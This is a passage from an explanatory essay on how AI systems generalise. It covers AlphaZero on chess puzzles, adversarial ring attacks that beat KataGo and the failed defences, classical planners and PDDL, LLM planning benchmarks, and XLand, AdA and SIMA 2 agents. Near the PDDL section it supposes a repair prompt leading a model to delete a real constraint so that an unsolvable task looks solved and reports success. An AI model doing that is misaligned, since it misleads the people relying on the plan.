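| Some self-play games start from the puzzles | 96.23% | 76.47% |
| The same, with extra exploration | 96.23% | 94.11% |

In the second row, the program received the puzzle positions but not the solutions. It played them out against itself and learned from the results, as in any other game. In the third row, the researchers also started it from positions partway through the multi-step puzzles and made its move choices more random. When they also varied the counter for the fifty-move rule, it solved the whole Penrose set.

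In the original Penrose position, White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. The program trained by ordinary self-play evaluated the position as a win before searching and as a loss afterward. The program trained on the puzzles evaluated it correctly both times.

Only the starting positions differed between the two cases; the rules, network design and search method were the same. The first program must therefore have been limited by its lack of experience with such positions, rather than by the rules of chess or the algorithm. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that there is "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in solving them.

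But the program had practised on the same puzzles it was tested on, so two further experiments checked whether it had learned anything more general. When the researchers split the Penrose set at random, trained the program on one part and tested it on the other, it solved 88.24 per cent. It solved only 11.76 per cent when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on the other. So what it learned helped with similar positions but carried over little to a different one. A person who understood the idea behind the first position would probably do better on the second. People had also chosen the new starting positions, because ordinary self-play did not lead to them.

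### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues then tried to get more varied experience without supplying puzzles. They trained a team of up to ten players that shared one network, with an extra input to show which player was to move. Player 0 was rewarded only for winning. The others also earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and the bonus disappeared once they were different enough. The team played as many training games in total as an ordinary AlphaZero.

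Player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, although it had played only some of those games. Choosing a player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points. But the researchers based each choice on the players' results in other games from the same opening, so the 50 points apply to openings they had already tried many times.

Puzzles offer no such record, so the program had to choose between the players' answers using its own search statistics. With this method, the quickly trained team solved 11 percentage points more of a set of 200 hard puzzles than player 0 did, but only about three points more of the Penrose set. With full training and 100 million simulations, the gain on the Penrose set vanished. The team often found a solution that the program then failed to choose. If the program had always picked a correct answer when one was available, the quickly trained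 team would have solved almost ten percentage points more of the Penrose set than it did. Universal search avoids this problem because it has a verifier that recognises a correct answer, while the program had only the players' own estimates.

On Lichess puzzles, a team of different players solved more than the best player did with the same number of separate searches, so variety helped beyond allowing more attempts.

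### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Puzzle composers needed considerable skill to find positions that confuse AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find such positions in Go. Players place stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures an opponent's connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

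Their attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no other advantage during the game and could only place stones or pass. Since an untrained attacker would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, it started against early versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

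The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting the scoring rules that Go programs use. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass. People would treat those stones as dead, but these rules require a player to capture them before the area counts. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained a second attacker against the corrected program.

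The second attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. An amateur would see the capture coming and could save the stones.

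KataGo measures its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker still beat it in 97.3 per cent of games. The attacker won 82 per cent of games when KataGo used a million visits and 72 per cent when it used ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten points. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and searching more did not help it.

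Even so, the attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, because each player has only one rating, and the attacker's would have to be both higher than KataGo's and lower than the amateurs'.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, which would normally guarantee the program victory against any opponent. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way.

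### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began using ring positions to start 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games, similar to what Zahavy and colleagues did with chess puzzles. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using just 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the improved KataGo, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

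Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on later versions, after Wu had added more of these positions. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research institute FAR.AI about the same project, gives the December 2023 result at the higher search setting. Each defended version faced an attacker trained specifically to beat it:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
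|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo had trained under that rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. It could therefore follow the rule perfectly and still misjudge the rule's consequences.

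As a second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A newly trained attacker won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. For the third defence, they used a transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that the original design might judge the safety of a group by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

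Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because two different network designs shared it. A program that plays only against itself has an opponent that makes the same mistakes. If neither side evaluates a ring as being in danger, neither will try to capture it, and the training games will contain little evidence that it can be captured. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, and think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo safe.

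KataGo versions from 2025 or 2026 may resist these attacks better. To show that, someone would have to train a new attacker against them, because the earlier defences also looked successful until the attacker adapted.

### Why a high rating leaves gaps

Go has about 10^172 possible positions. A billion games of 300 moves each would visit at most 3 × 10^11 of them, so a program has to evaluate almost every position by its resemblance to others. Self-play concentrates on the positions that two good players reach, which is an efficient way to become good at ordinary games. An attacker can instead give up some territory to reach positions where KataGo's evaluations are unreliable, because one large capture will more than make up for the loss.

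Elo does not reveal these gaps because it is calculated from results against the opponents a program has played. If those opponents never build rings or Penrose positions, the program can gain hundreds of points without getting any better at handling them. Training can even make a program worse in one part of a game while improving it in another, as happened with the Oware networks.

The rules of Go determine whether a player can capture a ring in any of these positions, and a complete search would find the answer. Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of self-play provably converges to play that no opponent can exploit, so in principle enough compute would remove these weaknesses. In practice, KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, and the attacker needed about 14 per cent of that compute to find a way to beat it. Tseng and colleagues therefore also judge a program by how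 much compute it takes to train an attacker against it. The version that had gone through nine rounds of defence lost most games at 512 visits to an attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of that version's training compute.

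## Planning programs and language models that plan

Stockfish cannot play Horde because its programmers wrote the goal of checkmate into its code. A planning program instead reads its vocabulary, moves and goal from a file. A user can switch it from stacking blocks to running a lift by changing only the file. In each case the program searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

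### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created an early program of this kind, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in 1957. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from a programming textbook, describes the goal as a single program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem". GPS was general only in a limited sense, because a person had to write that description. The description listed the objects, the operators that change them, and the possible differences between objects. A table showed which operators reduce which differences.

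GPS compared its current state with its goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operator that would reduce it. In an example from *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, it has to turn the formula "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so GPS tries a rule that swaps them. It then uses one rule to replace "if not P then Q" with "P or Q" and another to swap P and Q.

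According to UT Austin's notes on the General Problem Solver (GPS), people had to give the program new knowledge for each new subject, but they did not have to rewrite it. GPS could solve small puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which researchers used in 2025 to test language models. It could not handle realistic problems because the number of combinations grew too fast.

### Describing an action

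In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced STRIPS, a planner with a simpler way to describe actions. Most researchers now use a descendant of its notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the predicates (the properties and relations that can hold) and the actions. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

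The standard example is the blocks world. Suppose that block C is on block A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Two actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put x on y | x is on the table; nothing is on x; nothing is on y | x is on y | x is on the table; nothing is on y |
| Put x down | x is on y; nothing is on x | x is on the table; nothing is on y | x is on y |

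The shortest plan is to put C down, put B on C, and put A on B. A program that works on one part of the goal at a time may start by putting B on C, which achieves half the goal but buries A under two blocks, so the program has to undo that work later.

### Larger tasks

Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements: one with all three on the table, six with two stacked beside the third, and six with all three in one stack. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, and ten have 58,941,091.

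In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially. "Complete" means that STRIPS planning is as hard as any problem in that class. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly. Even writing down a plan can take too long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need more than a million.

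These are worst cases, and many tasks are much easier. In the blocks world, anyone can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. But a general planner isn't given this method, so it has to work out from the description which actions look promising.

LAMA, which Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal described in 2010, does this with two heuristics, or quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. The first comes from an easier version of the task in which nothing ever stops being true. The example has two possible first moves. Putting C down leaves two more actions in the easier task. Putting B on C leaves three, because B and C both have to come off A before A can go on B. This heuristic therefore favors exploring the first move before the second.

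LAMA's second heuristic counts landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. One landmark in the example is that nothing is on A. Since LAMA derives both estimates from the files, nobody has to write new ones for each domain. After it finds a plan, it uses its remaining time to search for better ones. Extra compute can therefore let it solve larger tasks or find better plans for tasks it can already solve.

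### A block that will not move

Suppose that somebody has glued B to the table, and the description has no predicate for glue. LAMA will return the same three-step plan, and a robot following it will get stuck at the second step. Searching for longer won't help, because B has to end up on C and every plan that the description allows involves lifting B. A plan-checking program would also accept this plan, because it uses the same description. If the robot observes the blocks again and requests a new plan, it will find B on the table with nothing on top, and the planner will again return a plan to put B on C.

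A person can fix this by adding the predicate "x is glued" and making "x is not glued" a precondition for lifting x. The planner would then correctly report that no plan exists. A program that learned from failure could partly fix the problem without a new predicate, by recording that B never moves. But that record would not apply to the next glued block.

The computer scientist John McCarthy called this kind of difficulty the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can always think of another condition, so no list of preconditions is complete. He also imagined someone answering the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who have to cross a river in a small boat, by proposing that they walk upstream to a bridge. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge. McCarthy's remedy was a form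 of logic in which one assumes there are no unusual circumstances except those one has reason to infer. This assumption is sensible, but it gives the wrong answer about B.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a different difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. In ordinary logic, a rule stating what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add a rule that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number. With n actions and m properties, a programmer might need m × n such rules. STRIPS avoids them by assuming that an action changes only what is listed in its effects. Putting C down therefore leaves B on the table without a separate rule.

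Philosophers often use "frame problem" more broadly, for the question of how anyone works out what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. In a 1984 story by Daniel Dennett, a robot has to save its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that checks the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The STRIPS convention doesn't help here, because it applies only after someone has chosen which facts belong in the description. Dreyfus's objection and Jaeger's large worlds concern that choice.

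### Language models as planners

People often write about glue, missing oars and unexpected bridges, so a language model trained on their text might supply facts that a problem description leaves out. Researchers first had to find out whether such a model could plan at all.

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues built a widely used test, PlanBench, in 2023. Its blocks-world tasks had at most five blocks, and most models of the time did badly on them. The test also included "Mystery" versions, which replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack". Renaming the actions doesn't affect a classical planner, because the formal system is the same, but early language models failed almost completely on these versions. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, did much better. Small models can still struggle. *How Far Are LLMs from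 Symbolic Planners* (2025) reports that Gemma 4 12B solved between 0 and 8 per cent of a set of blocks-world tasks, depending on the prompt.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including blocks-world tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. The researchers also made a second version of every task, in which they replaced all the names with random strings.

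| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu is small, and single attempts involve some luck. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved four more blocks-world tasks with random names than with normal ones. But GPT-3.5 had solved nothing, so the models have clearly improved a great deal.

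The models and the planners are good at different things. In Spanner, an agent collects single-use spanners on its way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts, but cannot go back for more. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. In LAMA's simplified version of the task, spanners can be reused, so one seems to be enough. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles on another planet, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Corrêa and colleagues say that language models do particularly well in domains with repetitive patterns of action.

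The models also produced several plans with more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps for a lift carrying passengers to their floors. In the blocks world, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table first, so it could solve some large tasks using knowledge of the domain, where a general planner has to search.

Renaming still makes the models worse, though much less than it used to. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). In its reasoning, it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have been remembering similar tasks from its training. Memory probably isn't the main reason it succeeded, because renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains and also by seven in the four it never recognised.

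The planners run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Planners are also clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan. The models worked from PDDL files that people had written, so their results measure how well they search a given frame. Noticing that something was missing from the files would not have helped a model on this test.

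### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail abruptly when puzzles get large enough. They tested the models on the Tower of Hanoi, a blocks-world task, a puzzle in which two colours of checkers swap places, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move.

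The models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which was seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing, where the three-pair puzzle takes 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that there is an inherent limit to how much extra run-time compute can help these models.

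In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found that the study had made the serious mistake of counting unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the test to smaller cases, and they point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway.

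Lawsen also blames the length of the answers, since models sometimes write that they are stopping to avoid making the list too long. But at ten tokens per move, even the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take only about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255, an error that stopping early does not explain.

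In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. For most practical purposes a correct program is as good as a list of moves, but it doesn't show that the model could produce the list.

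Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which require up to 200 moves, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzles can be solved by repeating one simple pattern, while the small ones leave few safe choices. So neither the length of a solution nor the number of pieces is a good measure of difficulty.

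Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the abrupt failures in long tasks. They asked three models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and supplied a rule that determines every move. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. In their account, small errors accumulate in the part of the network that picks out relevant tokens, and the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, it reduces to

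accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent for 50 moves, 63 per cent for 100 and 22 per cent for 200. A steady accumulation of noise can therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning ability. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks tested, but it failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because that model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula also doesn't explain mistakes in the first few moves of River Crossing.

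If accumulated errors are the problem, extra compute should be able to correct them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked for one move at a time and showed the model only the current state. They repeated each question until one answer was k votes ahead of all the others. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

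1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model gets each move right with probability 0.99 and there is no voting, it will probably make a mistake within 100 moves. Over the 1,048,575 moves that 20 disks require, a margin of three votes gives a 34 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a margin of four gives 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues completed a task of this length without an error, using relatively small models. The extra compute let the models carry out a much longer plan, but people had decided in advance what counted as a step, so the models didn't have to work out how to divide up the task.

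Letting a model run code can have a similar effect. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models evaluated deeply nested logic circuits. They got about 1 per cent right without tools and 88 per cent with code execution, even when unfinished answers counted as wrong.

### Language models that write the description

A language model can also write the PDDL, which defines the space that a planner then searches. According to *SPAR* (2025), most such methods give the model a finished domain file and ask only for the problem file. The model chooses the objects, starting facts and goal, but must describe them in a vocabulary that somebody else wrote.

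Models make some simple errors in these files. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization* mentions undeclared objects, missing starting facts and inconsistently used predicates. The repair instructions in *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) also cover mismatched parentheses and names that differ between the two files. The planning software detects many of these errors, and the system can send the software's error messages back to the model for another attempt.

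A well-formed description of the wrong task is harder to detect. In *Planetarium* (2024), Max Zuo and colleagues compared problem files from GPT-4o with the tasks the model was supposed to describe. Planning software could read 96.1 per cent of the files and solve 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent described the right task. Newer models probably do better, but a high rate of solvable files still wouldn't show that the descriptions were correct.

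*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested six models and found a related error. Models sometimes wrote a PDDL goal when the domain had no way to express or achieve what the person wanted, even though the prompt warned them that the domain might not be able to express the goal.

A model that also writes the domain file can define the vocabulary. If someone mentions that block B is glued down, the model can add a predicate for glue, which LAMA cannot do. It might also add a general precondition that a block must be free to move, but it cannot list everything that could go wrong.

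Automatic repair can undo this advantage. *PDDLCoder* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to fix files that are "currently unsolvable". But the task with the glued block is unsolvable when described correctly. A model following this prompt could make the task solvable by deleting the glue from the description, and the planner would then return a plan that fails at the second step. The software would report success, and no one would discover the mistake until someone tried to lift the block.

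## Agents trained on many generated games

A planner can switch to a new task once somebody writes a file describing it. In 2021, DeepMind automated task writing and trained a single network on the results, whereas AlphaZero had needed a separate network for each game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the generator, XLand, which produces small three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. DeepMind could then use extra compute to train the network on more games instead of giving it more practice at one.

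### How XLand makes and selects tasks

XLand builds each world from tiles on a grid, with ramps between the levels, and adds loose objects in three colours and four shapes. Up to three players can walk around and carry the objects. Each player has a gadget that can either freeze an object in place for five seconds or remove an object or player for three seconds.

The goals combine simple relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. A player earns a point for every step in which its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute game. A goal can also include alternatives, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow one. With 200 basic relations, and goals made of three alternatives with three relations each, there are more than 10^37 two-player games. A nine-by-nine grid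 allows more than 10^16 layouts.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. The training program therefore tests each one first, by having the agent and a player that moves at random play it ten times each. It accepts the task only if:

- the agent rarely gets a high score;
- the agent usually does better than the random player;
- the random player does badly.

With one possible choice of thresholds, the agent would train on a task only if it beat the random player by at least 2 points every time and never scored more than 450, and if the random player averaged less than 5. As the agent improves, it stops training on tasks it has mastered and starts on others that used to be too hard. When Stooke and colleagues switched off this selection, the agent's score on its weaker tasks fell by about 65 per cent.

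The final agent was tested on 11,746 tasks that it had not trained on, and it scored at least one point out of 900 in every task that a person could have solved. That shows a wide range, but one point is a low bar.

### Learning a new task within a few attempts

The 2021 agent had to play each new game well at the first attempt, while its successor, AdA, gets several attempts. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules that transform objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The agent may see all of a rule, part of it, or only that it exists.

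To make a single-player task, the generator starts with a goal, such as holding a black cube. It then adds one to four rules that produce the necessary objects when the player triggers them in order. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, and up to ten irrelevant objects. It also adds dead ends, rules that can use up something the player needs and produce only irrelevant objects. Finally, it selects what to hide from the player.

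During training, AdA gets one to six trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory, which stores the network's recent internal activity and covers about 1,800 steps, the length of six 40-second trials. AdA uses a transformer, which can draw on any part of this memory when it chooses an action. Training adjusts the parameters to increase reward over the whole series of trials, so it favours networks that use the early trials to find out how the task works. The researchers then freeze the parameters, so AdA can learn about a new task only through its memory. In Turing's comparison, the frozen parameters correspond to the constitution and the contents of the memory to the ordinary laws.

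One held-out task, called Wrong Pair Disappears, asks the player to hold a black cube when there isn't one in the world. It has two hidden rules, one that creates the cube and one that destroys the ingredients. Suppose that objects A and B make the cube, while A and C destroy each other. AdA's attempts might then go like this:

1. In the first trial, AdA carries A to C. Both vanish, so it can no longer make a cube and earns nothing.
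2. The world resets. With that failure in its memory, AdA carries A to B instead. A black cube appears, and AdA earns a point for every step in which it holds the cube.
3. In later trials, AdA goes straight to A and B by a shorter route, which leaves more time to hold the cube.

A 40-second trial has 300 steps, so holding the cube for the last 10 seconds earns 75 points and holding it for the last 30 earns 225. With one or two trials at this task, AdA sometimes found the solution and sometimes hit the dead end. With eight trials, its score in the last one was close to that of a version trained on the test tasks.

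### Held-out tasks and human players

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks with combinations of goals and rules that had not occurred in training, in worlds with new layouts. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80 per cent of the tasks.

The researchers also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. Both did better with more trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the people. The rate of improvement is better evidence than the scores, because the people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

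### Larger networks, more tasks and longer memory

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of the transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Larger networks scored higher on held-out tasks, especially with more trials and on the tasks where AdA was weakest. But they also need more compute per step, and when the researchers accounted for this, the largest network was not always the best choice. When both were trained from scratch, the network with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. It did better only when it spent the first 4 billion steps of training partly imitating a smaller agent that had already been trained.

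Bauer and colleagues also trained networks of the same size on either 200 million or 25 billion different tasks. The larger pool improved performance on held-out tasks, more so for the larger network. They suggest that large networks are especially prone to learning the peculiarities of a small pool. They also found that simple worlds can limit the benefit of a larger network. Simple environments may have held back Tierra and Avida in the same way.

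Lengthening AdA's memory from 600 to 4,200 steps also raised scores. The number of trials per task during training limited how long AdA kept improving. When trained with up to six trials per task, it stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the researchers trained it with up to 24 trials and gave it a longer memory, it could keep improving for more than half an hour.

### The generator is also a frame

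The main objection is that AdA's test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks. Both sets used the same colours and shapes, and every goal and rule was based on one of four relations (touching, near, holding and seeing) or its negation. A critic can therefore treat XLand as a single frame, like the program that redraws the rules of noughts and crosses before every game. This frame is much larger than any single game's, but people still fixed it in advance.

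AdA's version of XLand can generate at least 10^40 tasks, and the training pool of 25 billion contained at most one in 4 × 10^29 of them. AdA therefore cannot have memorised the solutions to the held-out tasks and must have learned something more general. But what it learned might work only in XLand, so the number of tasks does not answer the objection. The hand-written tasks don't settle this either, because the researchers wrote them using the same objects and relations. AdA's failure to use an object as a tool supports the objection, since the generator had given it almost no practice at this.

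An episode with the 2021 agent suggests the opposite. In every training world, the agent could reach the upper floors by a ramp. Stooke and colleagues put it in a world without one, where its goal was to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor. It threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. This resembles the test that Roli and colleagues imagined with the coconut, because the solution took several steps and nobody had told the agent that a slab could serve as a ramp. But the researchers selected this single episode, and the slab may have landed there by luck.

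A better test would use games that other people designed for other purposes. AdA can't take this test because it receives its goal as a short code for a relation and two objects, and there is no code for a goal like "chop down a tree".

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) avoided this problem by giving an agent the same interface as a human player. The agent receives the screen image and instructions in ordinary language, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements. It is based on Gemini Flash-Lite, a Google language model that also accepts images. The team trained it further on recordings of people playing games, then by trial and error on tasks whose results a program could check. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

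The team then tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft and in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, neither of which was part of this training. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, was not built on a language model and had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed two of 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. This count measures the range of tasks SIMA 2 could do but gives little indication of how reliably it did them.

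For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but never Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts at a selection of the tasks, they succeeded about 19 per cent of the time in Minecraft and 32 per cent in ASKA. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2's ability in a new game is approaching that of a person playing it for the first time. But people learned the basics within two or three tasks, so the comparison uses their weakest performance. They also tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 tended to fail because it explored badly.

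The team also tried settings less like the training games. In The Gunk, a story-driven game, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person gave it instructions. It used on-screen text to work out how to operate a suction tool that no training game had included. It could also find its way to landmarks in realistic scenes from Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. These were demonstrations without a measured success rate.

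Other developers report similar transfer. In *Lumine*, ByteDance Seed (2025) trained an agent in the game Genshin Impact, where it completed a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as a person. The developers say it also performs strongly in other games without further training. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports strong generalisation after training on data that included more than 20,000 hours of gameplay. Both agents started from pretrained models that handle language and images.

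People also play these games through a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Even if a critic calls these a frame, they cannot be the reason a program would be unable to learn something that a human player can.

### How much of the transfer comes from the language model

Some of SIMA 2's abilities clearly come from Gemini. Its gameplay training used only English, yet it can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin. It can also treat a picture of an axe followed by a picture of a tree as an instruction to chop down a tree. Gemini's training data probably included a lot of text about Minecraft, even though SIMA 2 had not trained on the game. ASKA is a better test in this respect, because it was released only in June 2024 and much less has been written about it.

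Gemini could hardly play at all without training on games. In the ten training environments, Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent of the tasks and the more capable Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent, even after the team had worked on their prompts. SIMA 2 came close to the success rate of experienced human players in those environments. The most likely explanation is that Gemini could already recognise a campfire or a zombie, and SIMA 2 learned from the games how to walk up to one.

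These results don't show how much of the transfer comes from each source. SIMA 2's advantage over SIMA 1 doesn't isolate Gemini's contribution, because the team also added a game and changed the training. The figures for Gemini alone come from the training environments, so they don't show how it would do in ASKA or Minecraft. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same network on the same gameplay, one starting from Gemini's parameters and the other from random ones, and test both in ASKA.

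*NitroGen* (2026) provides separate evidence that experience with other games helps. It describes a model that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. In games the model had not seen, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher than that of models trained from scratch. The gain is relative, so a success rate of 40 per cent would rise to about 61 per cent. AdA learned to adapt to new tasks within a few attempts without a pretrained language model, so that ability doesn't depend on one, but SIMA 2's success in games full of familiar objects probably does.

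Training on games also weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. Compared with the original model, SIMA 2 scored about 8 per cent lower on a coding test, 15 per cent lower on mathematics and 20 per cent lower on science. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, but they mean that SIMA 2's total range of abilities grew by less than its results in games suggest.

### Models that set their own tasks

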